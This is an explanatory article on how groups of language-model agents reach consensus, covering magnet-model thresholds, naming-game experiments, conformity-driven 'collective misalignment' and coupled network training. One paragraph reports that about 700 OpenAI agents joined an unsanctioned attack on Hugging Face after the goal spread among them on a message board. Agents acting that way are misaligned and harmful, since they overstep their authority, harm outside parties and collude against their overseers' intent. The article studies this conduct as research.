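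Suppose 70% of the group holds A. If β is 0.5, the next agent picks A with probability 0.60, and a series of such choices wears the majority down. If β is 1.5, the probability is 0.77 and the majority grows. Counting one round as the number of choices that gives each agent one turn on average, the collective opinion changes at the expected rate

dm/dt = tanh(βm) − m.

The group comes to rest where m = tanh(βm). For small m, tanh(βm) is close to βm, so the rate is about (β − 1)m. A small majority therefore shrinks when β is below 1 and grows when β is above 1. Below the threshold, m = 0 is the only resting point, and the group returns to it after every disturbance. Above the threshold the even split is still a solution, but an unstable one, and two new resting points appear at equal distances on either side of it:

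| β | Resting value of \|m\| | Share holding the majority option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.1 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.96 | 98% |
| 3 | 0.995 | 99.7% |

This is the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which atoms point up or down and β is the inverse of temperature. Above a critical temperature, heat scrambles the atoms faster than they can align, and the metal loses its magnetism.

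The threshold does not apply to averaging agents because the pull between two of them grows with the gap between their views, so noise that widens the gap also strengthens the pull. An agent choosing between options responds to the majority, which noise shrinks, leaving no majority to follow if the group becomes evenly split.

### From a large majority to everyone

At β = 1.5, a group of 50 agents settles with three or four dissenters on average, and a group of 1,000 with about 70. This is statistical consensus, in which the dissenters keep changing. The group is unanimous only when every dissenter has switched back at the same time, which happens now and then in a group of 50 and practically never in a group of 1,000.

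When β is large, the dissenting share is close to e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N e^(−2β) dissenters. That number falls to one when

β = ½ log N,

where log is the natural logarithm. The second threshold is therefore 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, reach the same formula by asking when ordinary random fluctuations are large enough to carry the group from its resting point to unanimity. It marks a gradual crossover, unlike the threshold at β = 1. Their algebra, followed exactly, gives ½ log 2N, which would be 2.30 and 3.80.

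Above the crossover, chance soon gives one option a lead of about 1/√N, which then grows like e^((β−1)t) and becomes large after roughly log N / (2(β − 1)) rounds. The last dissenters must still wait for a turn to choose again, which takes about another log N rounds. With β = 3.75, reaching agreement takes about 5 rounds in total for 50 agents and 8 for 1,000. Below the crossover, agreement requires a rare coincidence, and the expected wait grows exponentially with N.

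Unanimity at the crossover is also brief. With β = 1.96, an agent that sees everyone else on A still picks B about 2% of the time, so in a unanimous group of 50, about one agent switches to B each round. Stopping each run at the first unanimous moment would therefore record full agreement that would not have lasted.

These thresholds assume that every agent sees the whole group. If agents sit on a square grid and see only their four nearest neighbours, different regions can settle on different options, and the first threshold rises from 1 to about 1.76. This value follows from Lars Onsager's 1944 solution for a magnet on a grid. On a long ring where each agent sees two neighbours, no finite β is enough. A sparse network can therefore prevent choosing agents from agreeing, whereas it only slows averaging agents, which do eventually agree on a ring.

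### Oscillators and flocks

The same kind of threshold appears where agents have no discrete options at all. In the 1970s Yoshiki Kuramoto studied oscillators that each run at their own natural speed and pull on one another's timing, much as fireflies do when they flash together. If θᵢ is the position of oscillator i in its cycle and ωᵢ its natural speed, then

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + (K/N) Σⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ),

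where K is the coupling strength. A number r measures how closely the oscillators keep time, from 0 when they are scattered around the cycle to 1 when they move as one. The pull on each oscillator has strength Kr, so it fades as the group scatters, just as the majority's pull does.

An oscillator can keep pace with the group only if its natural speed differs from the average by less than Kr. Let g(ω) describe how the natural speeds are distributed around their average, with a single symmetric peak there. Adding up the contributions of all the oscillators that keep pace gives a condition that r must satisfy:

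r = Kr ∫ cos²θ g(Kr sin θ) dθ, for θ between −π/2 and π/2.

Dividing by r and letting r shrink to zero leaves 1 = K g(0) π/2. Synchrony therefore begins at

K = 2 / (π g(0)).

If natural speeds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 radian per second, g(0) is 0.399 and the critical coupling is 1.60. Doubling the standard deviation doubles the critical coupling.

In Kuramoto's model, the obstacle to synchronisation is a lasting difference between agents, which is not strictly noise, but random disturbances have the same effect. Hidetsugu Sakaguchi showed in 1988 that identical oscillators drifting at random with diffusion strength D synchronise only when the coupling strength K exceeds 2D.

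In 1995, Tamás Vicsek and colleagues found a noise threshold for agreement among moving particles. The particles follow the heading-averaging rule for which Jadbabaie and colleagues later proved convergence, but with a random error added at every step. They come to move in a common direction if the error is small, but never if it is large. Because headings lie on a circle, those that point every way cancel out and leave no average direction to follow.

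### Ten language models and two letters

De Marzo's group applied the magnet formula to language models in a study that first appeared in 2024 and was published in *Science Advances* in 2026. The figures below come from the preprint's April 2025 version. The group took ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families and built groups of 50 copies. The agents chose between the letters k and z, which gave them no reason to prefer either. Each group began evenly split. At each step, one agent saw a list of the other agents, under random names, and the letter each supported. It then had to reply with the letter it wanted to support. The prompt referred to the other agents as "your friends" but did not include an instruction to conform. Agents had no memory and did not see their own previous choice.

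After ten rounds, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo had reached complete agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo had reached it in none. Llama 3 70B had moved clearly toward agreement but had not fully reached it.

The formula for P(m) fitted nine of the ten models well. The exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, leaned slightly against small majorities. For most models, β fell as the group grew, while the β needed for unanimity rises with group size, so the two must eventually cross. De Marzo and colleagues call the crossing point the *critical group size*. They estimate it at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still above the required value at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried. Using ½ log 2N as the required value instead would lower the three estimates somewhat.

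They also let a group of 150 Llama 3 70B agents split whenever ten rounds ended without full agreement. The two factions then started again as separate groups. The splitting continued until the groups were small enough to agree, and one group of 25 did so quickly.

Across models, the critical size grew roughly exponentially with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The AlphaGalileo press release *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* compares these sizes with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 200 people a person can keep up social ties with, and concludes that language models are much better at reaching a shared solution. The comparison is loose because Dunbar's number concerns relationships, and the study did not test whether groups of people could settle on k or z. The estimate for the largest groups also rests on few runs. For GPT-4 Turbo, the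 average times to agree come from three runs at 500 agents and one at 1,000.

In Dolan (2026), *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, De Marzo describes the setup as deliberately minimal and expects goals or rewards to make coordination easier. That may hold when the rewards favour agreement, but agents with conflicting goals might well find coordination harder. The experiment did not test that case.

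### Newer models

All ten models date from 2023 or 2024, and developers have since replaced them. More recent measurements confirm that language models follow majorities but cast doubt on the decline in β with group size. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) estimated β for nine models, including GPT-5 mini and a light version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 100 pairs of options such as "cats" and "dogs" or "globalism" and "nationalism". In the three models tested with groups of 20 to 500 agents, β held steady or rose slightly as the group grew. In the three model families with two sizes to compare, the larger model usually had the higher β, although the difference was pronounced in only one family. Because these options carry meaning, the study does not directly repeat the test with letters.

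*Physics of Agents* (2026) fits separate strengths to concordant connections and to discordant ones, which could keep two camps apart. Across four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B, the concordant strengths lay between 0.99 and 3.03, while the discordant ones never exceeded 0.73. This favours consensus over a stable split. These strengths are parameters of a different formula, so they cannot be compared directly with the thresholds for β.

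### Does the critical size come from reading a long list?

If β did not depend on group size, a group with β above 1 would keep its majority however large it became. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) therefore argues that a critical size exists only because some models read long lists poorly. On this account, β measures how well an agent can detect a narrow majority among N entries, and the limit on group size comes from the agents' perception.

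Itkin gave the original prompt to six models, using lists of different lengths. When three quarters of the list supported one letter, all six models followed the majority every time at every length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 also always followed narrow majorities, and β stayed at about 1.9 for DeepSeek's chat model. For GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B, β declined as the lists grew longer, and their response to narrow majorities weakened. When Itkin added the exact tally to GPT-4o's prompt, its decline disappeared.

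The tally experiment is good evidence that the form in which agents receive information affects whether they can agree, but weaker evidence that GPT-4o could not read the list. Itkin also gave GPT-4o a task where it only had to say which opinion was more common, and its β did not fall as the list got longer. Itkin uses this result to rule out a general effect of prompt length. But the result is also hard to reconcile with a limit on perception, because a model that can name the majority in a long list has read the list well enough.

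A counting test by De Marzo's group supports the same conclusion. The group asked models for the more frequent letter in a sequence, often a nearly balanced one. With 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time, GPT-4o 76% and GPT-4 Turbo 75%, yet GPT-3.5 Turbo barely followed majorities in the social task. Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell only from 81% at 51 letters to 75% at 501. Perhaps these models can find the majority when asked for it, but do so less reliably when they have to work out for themselves that it matters. A tally would help with both kinds of task.

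The disagreement is partly about what "critical size" means. Itkin defines it as the size at which β falls to 1 and even a lasting majority becomes impossible, and attributes that criterion to the original study. The preprint defines it as the size at which β falls to ½ log N and unanimity becomes impractical. DeepSeek has a constant β of 1.9, so its critical size is infinite by Itkin's criterion, because about 97% of a group of any size will hold the same letter. By the preprint's criterion it is about 45 agents, because in larger groups the remaining 3% amounts to more than one dissenter. The difference in definition may also explain some of the gap between Itkin's estimate of about 900 agents for GPT-4o and the earlier figure of 80.

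Whoever runs such a group has to decide which of these outcomes counts as agreement, because a vote can tolerate 3% dissent but a procedure that waits for every agent to confirm may never finish.

### Agreement through sampling alone

A group can also reach agreement when nothing draws its members toward the majority. Suppose that each agent, on its turn, copies another agent chosen at random. It picks A with a probability equal to A's share of the group, so P(m) = ½(1 + m). A's share stays the same on average, but it still changes by chance. Once it reaches 0% or 100%, the group stays in agreement because nobody is left to copy who holds the other option. The probability that the group agrees on A equals A's share at the start.

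Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, shows that language models can agree in nearly this way and calls the process *memetic drift*. In the model, each agent holds a probability for every possible label. A speaker says a label picked at random according to its probabilities, and the listener moves its own probabilities a fraction α of the way toward that label. If a listener at 50% for each of two labels hears "A" and α is 0.2, it moves to 60% for A. It is then more likely to say "A" to other agents, who treat this as evidence for A even though the original choice was arbitrary.

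If speakers could transmit their full probabilities, this would be DeGroot's averaging, and a group whose members all started at 50% would stay there forever. Agreement arises only because speakers reduce their probabilities to single labels, which adds noise. This noise can produce consensus, whereas noise in the magnet model prevents it, because here the noise dies out as agents become certain. In the magnet model, an agent with a finite β keeps a fixed chance of disagreeing with even a unanimous group. If agents also sometimes choose at random, regardless of what they have heard, drift can keep a group in agreement only when such choices are rarer than about one in N. Alan Kirman found this in 1993 in a model of ants choosing between two food sources.

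Tanaka's theory predicts that agreement takes a number of messages proportional to N²/α². A group twice as large needs four times as many messages, or twice as many per agent. In the experiments, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 agents repeatedly named an object using three neutral labels and received no reward. For both models, the number of messages needed for about 95% of answers to use the same label grew roughly as N², as predicted. When GPT-4o speakers sent several sampled labels at once, early progress toward agreement slowed roughly in proportion to the number of labels sent, because a larger sample represents the speaker's view with less random error.

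Measuring the time to agree at several group sizes can help identify the mechanism. The number of rounds grows with log N when agents follow the majority strongly, in proportion to N under drift, and exponentially with N when β is too low for unanimity. Under drift, the winning label in a small group is nearly random, but even a slight bias comes to determine the winner as the group grows.

### Measuring β and h

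A short experiment on a single agent can show on which side of the thresholds a group will fall. The experimenter fixes the group size and writes lists of invented peers with different majorities, say from m = −0.8 to m = 0.8. Each list goes to the agent many times, with new names and a new order, and the experimenter records how often it chooses A. The formula to fit is

P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1],

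where h is the agent's *bias*, its lean toward A regardless of the majority. An agent with h = 0.1 behaves as if m were 0.1 higher than it is. Rearranging turns the curve into a straight line:

½ log(P / (1 − P)) = β(m + h).

The line has slope β and crosses zero at m = −h. Logistic regression estimates β and h from the raw choices.

Suppose an agent chooses A 80% of the time at m = 0.4 and 30% of the time at m = −0.4. The left-hand side is ½ log(0.8/0.2) = 0.693 at the first point and ½ log(0.3/0.7) = −0.424 at the second. The slope is 1.117/0.8, so β is about 1.40. Dividing 0.693 by β and subtracting 0.4 gives h of about 0.097. A group of such agents can sustain a majority, but 50 of them will rarely be unanimous, because unanimity requires a β near 2.

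Such a result needs a lot of data. If the percentages come from 100 answers each, the standard error of β is about 0.2, so the data barely exclude a β of 1, and h could easily be zero. With 1,000 answers each, the error in β falls below 0.07. Two majorities are also too few to test the formula, because some curve of this shape passes through any two such points. With five or more, researchers could detect an agent like GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose choices do not follow the curve.

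Option names can distort the fit badly. Models in the 2024 experiments strongly preferred "yes" to "no", whatever their peers supported. The usual remedy is to swap the names at random between trials, which worked for k and z because the models only slightly preferred one to the other. When "yes" and "no" were swapped, the averaged curve did not rise steadily with the majority, and it did not approach 1 even when all the peers agreed. If the real task uses meaningful names, it is better to leave them in place and let h account for the preference.

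The experimenter should also shuffle the list for every query. If all the supporters of A come first, a model that gives more weight to the last entries will seem biased against A. Wording can distort the results as much as order can. Two of five phrasings gave Llama 3 70B a curve of a very different shape. In the 2026 tests on three newer models, all five phrasings preserved the shape but changed β and h somewhat. The models' temperature setting, which controls how randomly they pick words, made little difference in either study.

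A β measured at one group size should not be used for another, because β fell with size in the older models and held steady or rose in some newer ones. Very small groups also make a large β hard to measure. The narrowest majority ten agents can form is 60 to 40, so if a model follows every majority it sees, the results give only a lower limit for β. Like Yang's coupling gain, β may also change with the kind of message, or if agents remember their last answer. The β in this formula describes answers to a prompt and does not measure coupling between parameters during training.

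Finally, β and h have to come from the same fit. An agent that chooses A 80% of the time at m = 0.4 might be following the majority, or it might choose A 80% of the time whatever the others do. Only a list with a majority for B can distinguish these cases. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, appeared to reach consensus on a grid, but the fitted coupling between neighbours was close to zero and the bias was far larger. Most of the time, the agents agreed because each independently leaned the same way.

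## Predicting which option the group will settle on

When agents influence one another, the group may settle on an option that its members would not have chosen on their own. It may follow whichever option happened to get ahead early, or it may keep the majority it started with. The outcome depends on the agents' bias, their majority force β, the starting majority and the size of the group.

### The naming game

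The *naming game* models how a population comes to share a word without anyone in charge. In its simplest version, each agent keeps a list of words for a single object. At every step, two agents meet at random, and one says a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener already has that word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds it. Suppose the speaker's list is {A, B} and the listener's is {B, C}. If the speaker says B, both keep only B, but if it says A, the listener's list becomes {A, B, C}. The lists grow at first, then shrink until every agent has the same single word. Because no word has an advantage over another, chance determines which one the population settles on.

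Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play a version of this game. Groups of 24 copies of one model met in random pairs, and each agent chose one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt contained the agent's last five rounds, with its own choices, its partners' choices and the points, and an instruction to maximise its own score. It did not mention a larger group, so the agents had no reason to seek agreement beyond the pair.

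Groups of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled on a single letter within about 15 rounds, while groups of the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached consensus, as did groups that chose from all 26 letters. With the whole alphabet available, the groups systematically settled on A, because individual agents overwhelmingly chose A on their first move. Even when agents chose from ten letters that did not include A, some letters won much more often than others, and these letters differed between models.

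### A preference that no single agent shows

In two of the four models, individual agents showed no measurable preference that explained which of the ten letters their groups favoured. To find the source, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. No model showed a significant preference on its first move, but the groups favoured one letter in every model. The researchers call the favoured letter the *strong* convention and the other the *weak* one.

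Llama 3.1 70B chose M first in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is indistinguishable from an even split. After one round, agents that had matched their partner repeated their letter 99% of the time, and agents that had failed to match switched 97% of the time. The second choice was therefore balanced too, with 48.7% for M.

On their third choice, agents favored M over Q. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85% of the time, while an agent that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q only 45% of the time. The two figures would have been equal if the model had treated the letters alike. Across all the likely histories, agents chose M 56% of the time on this choice. They then met M more often in successful rounds, which led them to use it again. Shuffling the letters in every prompt ruled out their order as the cause. The effect also appeared in the version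 of Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning, so instruction tuning cannot be the only cause.

A test of one agent without a history would have missed this preference, because it exists only in the agent's reactions to particular histories.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise two objections to calling these conventions spontaneous. They argue that the simulation code removes some of an agent's options after a match, which makes later matches almost inevitable. They also suspect that the models are reproducing training data about such games. When they described the set-up to fourteen models, ten times each, most models identified it as a coordination game and answered correctly that the best move after a success is to repeat it. Fewer predicted that the whole group would converge.

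In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the original team accepts that contamination can spoil some experiments but maintains that genuine group dynamics can still be studied. The dispute bears more on whether a group agrees than on which option it settles on. A model may well have learned from its training data that players in coordination games converge, but that would not lead it to choose M in particular. The objection about pruning is also weaker against the team's later work, in which an agent forgets only its oldest round, whatever the result, and most groups still converge.

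### Larger groups leave less to chance

The later paper, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), varied the size of the group. It used four models (GPT-4o, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 70B and QwQ-32B, a Qwen model) and eleven pairs of words with social meaning, such as "man" and "woman". As before, the agents started with empty memories, remembered five rounds and earned points for matching.

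Running thousands of language models at once would have cost too much. But with two words to choose from and five rounds remembered, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories, including those of fewer than five rounds. Flint and colleagues therefore recorded each model's probability of choosing either word for every possible memory, then simulated agents that followed these tables. Group sizes ranged from two to a million, according to Quadir's account for City St George's, University of London. In the study's preprint, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) compared simulated groups with groups of live models in three cases and found close agreement.

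In groups of 24, interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways. It *amplified* some, so that a mild preference became a near-certain outcome. It *created* others, as when groups of neutral GPT-4o agents came to favour "African" over "White". It also *reversed* some, as when individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay" but their groups usually settled on "gay". The minimal naming game produces only amplification, even with a fixed bias added. The option a group settled on also depended on the model. Groups of Qwen and Phi converged on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama on "his", although the models' individual preferences were almost identical.

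For every model and word pair, the winning word was more predictable in larger groups. GPT-4o groups settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and nearly all runs with 1,000. Above some threshold size, every group that reached consensus picked the same word. The threshold was as low as two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and around 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". A few combinations of model and word pair did not reliably produce a consensus. Large Llama groups often stayed mixed on "old" and "young" and on "less" and "more".

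In a small group, the first few choices can determine which option the group settles on before any agent has built up much memory. In a large group, no chance outcome early on affects every agent, so most agents go through several rounds of mixed results before the group agrees, and their reactions to those results determine its choice. This explains how a preference can reverse as a group grows. For example, Llama groups turned against "straight" only when they had six or more agents.

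The magnet formula from the previous section shows how quickly chance loses its hold. Suppose that a group of N agents starts evenly split, with β above 1 and a small bias h toward A. At first the collective opinion changes at the expected rate (β − 1)m + βh, while random choices add a variance of about 2/N per round. The early majority then grows into a lasting one, and the probability that it forms on B is approximately

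Φ(−βh √(N/(β − 1))),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. With β = 1.4 and h = 0.01, an agent facing an even split picks A 50.7% of the time, a lean that a test with 1,000 trials would probably miss. The probability that the group nevertheless goes to B is about 44% for 50 agents, 24% for 1,000 and 1% for 10,000. Because the bias counts in proportion to √N, a bias half as large needs a group four times the size to have the same effect.

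This calculation and the threshold sizes both assume that the group starts without a majority. In the preprint's stability table, consensus on either word is stable in 32 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, meaning that a large group which already shares the weak word will return to it after a small disturbance. The strong word wins from empty memories because that starting point lies in its *basin of attraction*, the set of states that lead to consensus on that word. A group with a different history could settle on the weak word and stay there.

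### When a starting majority can hold out

Agents without memory are easier to analyse, because β and h describe them completely. Suppose again that they favour A, so h is positive. The group comes to rest where m = tanh(β(m + h)). Undoing the tanh gives h = artanh(m)/β − m. At a resting point with a majority for B, m is negative, so write m = −x with x between 0 and 1:

h = x − artanh(x)/β.

The right-hand side is zero at x = 0. If β is 1 or less, it falls as x grows, so the equation has no solution for positive h and every group ends up with a majority for A. If β is above 1, the right-hand side rises to a peak and then falls. If the bias h is smaller than the peak, the equation has two solutions. The one with the larger x is a stable majority for B, and the other is the tipping point between that majority and the one for A. If h is larger than the peak, the equation has no solution, so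 no majority for B can last.

To find the peak, set the slope of the curve, 1 − 1/(β(1 − x²)), to zero. This gives x = √(1 − 1/β), and putting that value back into the equation gives the height of the peak:

|h| = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

A majority that goes against the agents' own bias can persist if |h| is below this boundary. Such a majority is a *metastable state*, one that lasts very long although the agents' bias favours another. The boundary rises steeply with β:

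| β | Largest bias that a contrary majority can withstand | How often an agent with that bias picks its favourite at an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.02 | 51% |
| 1.4 | 0.11 | 58% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |

In the last row, agents that would choose A 93% of the time from an even split can still get stuck in a majority for B.

The agent in the earlier fitting example had β = 1.40 and h = 0.097. At that β the boundary is 0.5345 − 0.5965/1.40, or about 0.108, so the agent's bias is just small enough that a group of such agents could settle on either option, depending on where it starts. In the original data, the agent picked A 30% of the time when 30% of the group held A, so a group at that point has no tendency to move either way. If more than 30% hold A at the start, the group settles with about 94% on A. If fewer do, it settles with about 82% on B, the option its members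 are biased against.

How long the group stays there depends on its size, which does not appear in the formula for the boundary. This close to the boundary, random choices bring a group of 50 back to an even split after about 25 rounds on average. With 1,000 agents this takes several hundred rounds, and with 10,000 it practically never happens. A stronger majority force also makes the group stay longer. With β = 2 and the same bias, even 50 agents would take thousands of rounds to return to an even split.

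### How common these states are

De Marzo and colleagues applied the boundary to their 2026 measurements of β and h. The measurements cover nine models and 100 opinion pairs, and come from agents without memory. More than 60% of the pairs fell in the metastable region for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, compared with about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

The boundary also predicted what groups of 50 agents did. For each model, De Marzo and colleagues took 20 random pairs of options and started ten runs with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured option. Groups inside the region mostly stayed with that option, and groups outside it returned to the one they favoured. In more detailed runs with Gemma, evenly split groups always moved toward "gender self-identification" and away from "biological sex classification". When 70% of the agents started on "biological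 sex classification", some runs moved toward it and some moved away. When 90% started on it, almost all runs stayed with it. Between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", Gemma's bias was so strong that every group chose renewable energy from any starting point. Groups of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did not stay on the disfavoured option in the gender pair either.

These percentages depend on which pairs the researchers chose, and changing the prompt moved some pairs across the boundary. Both commercial models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so the percentages may not hold for models that reason before answering. Larger groups offer no obvious protection, because as the list of peers grew longer, the bias tended to shrink but β did not, which moves a pair toward the metastable region.

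The biases were positively correlated between most pairs of models, most strongly within a family, so a group of different models would often lean the same way as its members rather than cancel out their biases. De Marzo and colleagues did not test mixed groups.

### Whether a settled group can shift

Both research teams also studied how stable a consensus is when some agents never change their answer. In the naming game, Flint Ashery and colleagues let a group settle on one letter and then added fixed agents that always played the other. The share of fixed agents needed to move the group ranged from 2% with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2. Earlier laboratory experiments with people had found a threshold of about 25%. Moving a group took more fixed agents when it had settled on the strong letter than when it had settled on the weak one. Llama 3.1 groups left the weak letter even without fixed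 agents, which fits the idea that some conventions that look settled are not stable.

De Marzo and colleagues then removed the fixed agents to see whether the change would last. On the gender pair, a group of 50 Gemma agents in the metastable region moved to its disfavoured option while 35 fixed agents supported it, and stayed there after those agents were removed. On energy, 225 fixed agents shifted a group outside that region, but only while they were present.

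This dependence on past conditions is called *hysteresis*. For example, a piece of iron can stay magnetised after the magnet is gone. No agent in the Gemma group remembered the fixed agents, but each still saw a majority on the list, which was enough to sustain that majority. An observer who saw only the present agents and their prompts could not tell which option the group would hold, because that depends on what happened earlier.

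The team raised and lowered the number of fixed agents in small steps and recorded when the majority flipped. The flips came at different points when the number was rising than when it was falling, and on average they followed the magnet formula closely. Some of the gap between those points may exist only because the group had too little time to settle. It had 50 updates after each change, and if an update is one agent's choice, as elsewhere in the study, each agent had about one turn. Even a group with a single stable state would lag behind changes that fast. The shift that remained after the fixed agents had left is better evidence that both states are stable.

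According to the preprint, fixed agents amounting to less than 10% of a group can sometimes cause a lasting shift. By its formula, though, a minority that small can move a group to an option the group's members disfavour only if β is below about 1.5. For agents with no bias, the minority needed is about 8% of the group's size at β = 1.4, 19% at β = 2 and 32% at β = 3. Stronger conformity (higher β) therefore lets a group hold a wider range of options that its members disfavour, and makes any existing consensus harder to dislodge, including one that the members favour.

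### Misaligned with what?

Both 2026 studies call a group "misaligned" when it settles on an option contrary to its agents' own preference. Flint and colleagues distinguish this from a conflict with human values. De Marzo and colleagues compare the group's position with the one it would reach from an even split. Their discussion also warns of populations that deviate from human values, but the experiments did not measure such deviation. Many of the option pairs, such as "pizza" and "pasta" or "he" and "she", have no right answer. Others pair opposing political values. A few, such as "climate change believer" and "climate change skeptic", involve a fact, but β and h are fitted in the same way whichever side is right.

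Groups of agents can also settle on a goal that clearly conflicts with what people intended. In July 2026, about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an unsanctioned attack on the company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the goal spread through a shared message board. According to the report, agents joined because they expected the attack to help the board's collective project and were inclined to help their "peers".

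In the magnet model, the pull of a majority can also protect a correct answer. Suppose that agents with β = 2 would choose a popular myth 60% of the time when the group is evenly split, which corresponds to a bias of about 0.10. A large group that starts evenly split will settle on the myth. But if slightly more than 60% hold the correct answer at the start, the group will settle with about 96% holding it, despite every member's bias toward the myth. De Marzo and colleagues would class this second group as misaligned, even though most of its members are correct.

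## Training agents on one another: what they converge to

The language models in the experiments so far changed their answers but not their parameters, so most of their influence on one another ended with the prompt. When agents train on one another, the influence changes their parameters and carries over to later tasks. Whether the group then agrees on something correct depends on what else, if anything, the training includes, such as the agents' own data or a former teacher.

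### Coupled networks with data of their own

Arola-Fernández and Lacasa (2023), in *An effective theory of collective deep learning*, studied groups of N neural networks with the same architecture. When every network is linked to every other, each parameter follows the rule

θᵢ(t+1) = θᵢ(t) − η∇Lᵢ + (ησ/N) Σⱼ (θⱼ(t) − θᵢ(t)).

Here θᵢ is a parameter of network i, and Lᵢ is that network's *loss*, which measures its error on its own training data. The term −η∇Lᵢ is ordinary gradient descent, a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The *learning rate* η scales the step. The last term pulls θᵢ toward the same parameter in the other networks, and the coupling strength σ sets how strong the pull is. This works like DeGroot's averaging, applied to parameters instead of opinions.

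A case with two agents shows how the two terms combine. Each agent has a single parameter m. The first agent's data fit best with m = 1 and the second's with m = 0. Without weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), the agents follow

dm₁/dt = (1 − m₁) + (σ/2)(m₂ − m₁)

dm₂/dt = (0 − m₂) + (σ/2)(m₁ − m₂).

Adding the equations cancels the coupling terms, so the mean settles at 0.5 for any σ. Subtracting them shows that the gap between the agents settles at 1/(1 + σ). At σ = 3 the gap is 0.25, and the agents settle at 0.625 and 0.375. They never agree exactly because their own data keep pulling them apart. Unlike in DeGroot's model, their starting values don't affect where they settle.

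| σ | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Average squared error if the right answer is 0.5 | Average squared error if the right answer is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.003 | 0.25 |

The average squared error is the squared error of the group's mean plus the spread of the agents around that mean. Coupling reduces only the spread. If the right answer is 0.5, the mean is already correct and strong coupling removes almost all the error, but if the right answer is 1, a squared error of 0.25 remains however strong the coupling.

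Arola-Fernández and Lacasa's theory uses the pooled data of all the agents as the test set. This makes the average correct by construction, so the theory cannot show what coupling does when the pooled data are wrong.

### Ten networks, one digit each

Arola-Fernández and Lacasa tested the theory on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained ten networks, each on images of only one digit, and tested them on separate images of all ten digits. Without coupling, each network recognised only its own digit, so its accuracy was about 10%. As the coupling grew past a critical point, accuracy rose abruptly and eventually came close to 100%, so that a network trained only on threes could also recognise zeros.

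The test images were new, so the networks could not have succeeded by memorising them. But the ten training sets together covered exactly the digits in the test, with the standard labels. The update rule does not depend on whether a label is correct, so if one network had trained on sevens labelled as ones, coupling could have spread that mistake too.

In networks with hidden layers (layers between the input and the output), increasing the coupling first made the loss worse over an intermediate range, and deeper networks needed stronger coupling before they learned collectively. Arola-Fernández and Lacasa attribute this to a transition in which parameters that had averaged to zero across the group take on a common direction.

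Averaging parameters is also riskier than averaging answers, because two networks that give identical answers can produce a network that gives different ones when their parameters are averaged. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b gives the same output with a = b = 1 as with a = b = −1. Averaging those two settings gives a = b = 0, which makes the output zero for every input.

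In networks with two hidden layers, the result also depended on earlier training. When the researchers started with uncoupled networks and raised the coupling strength σ in steps, keeping the parameters from each step, collective learning began at a higher σ than when they started with new networks at each value. A coupling that works for new networks may therefore be too weak for networks that have already trained apart. Extremely strong coupling destroys learning because the parameters either shrink toward zero or grow without limit.

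At σ = 30, the accuracy of networks with one hidden layer depended on which digit was in the image but not on which network classified it. The networks had become so similar that they made the same mistakes, so a vote among them would have barely improved accuracy.

The paper closes by suggesting that the framework could help with the alignment problem when separately trained models interact. This would require at least one network's loss to reflect what people intend.

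### Learning from peers alone

Agents without data of their own can learn only from each other. *Interacting Neural Networks* (Kinzel, Metzler and Kanter, 2000) analyses this case with *perceptrons*, the simplest neural networks. A perceptron multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and outputs +1 or −1, depending on the sign of the total. At each step, two perceptrons receive the same random input. Each adjusts its weights to bring its output closer to the other's, but only if the outputs differ.

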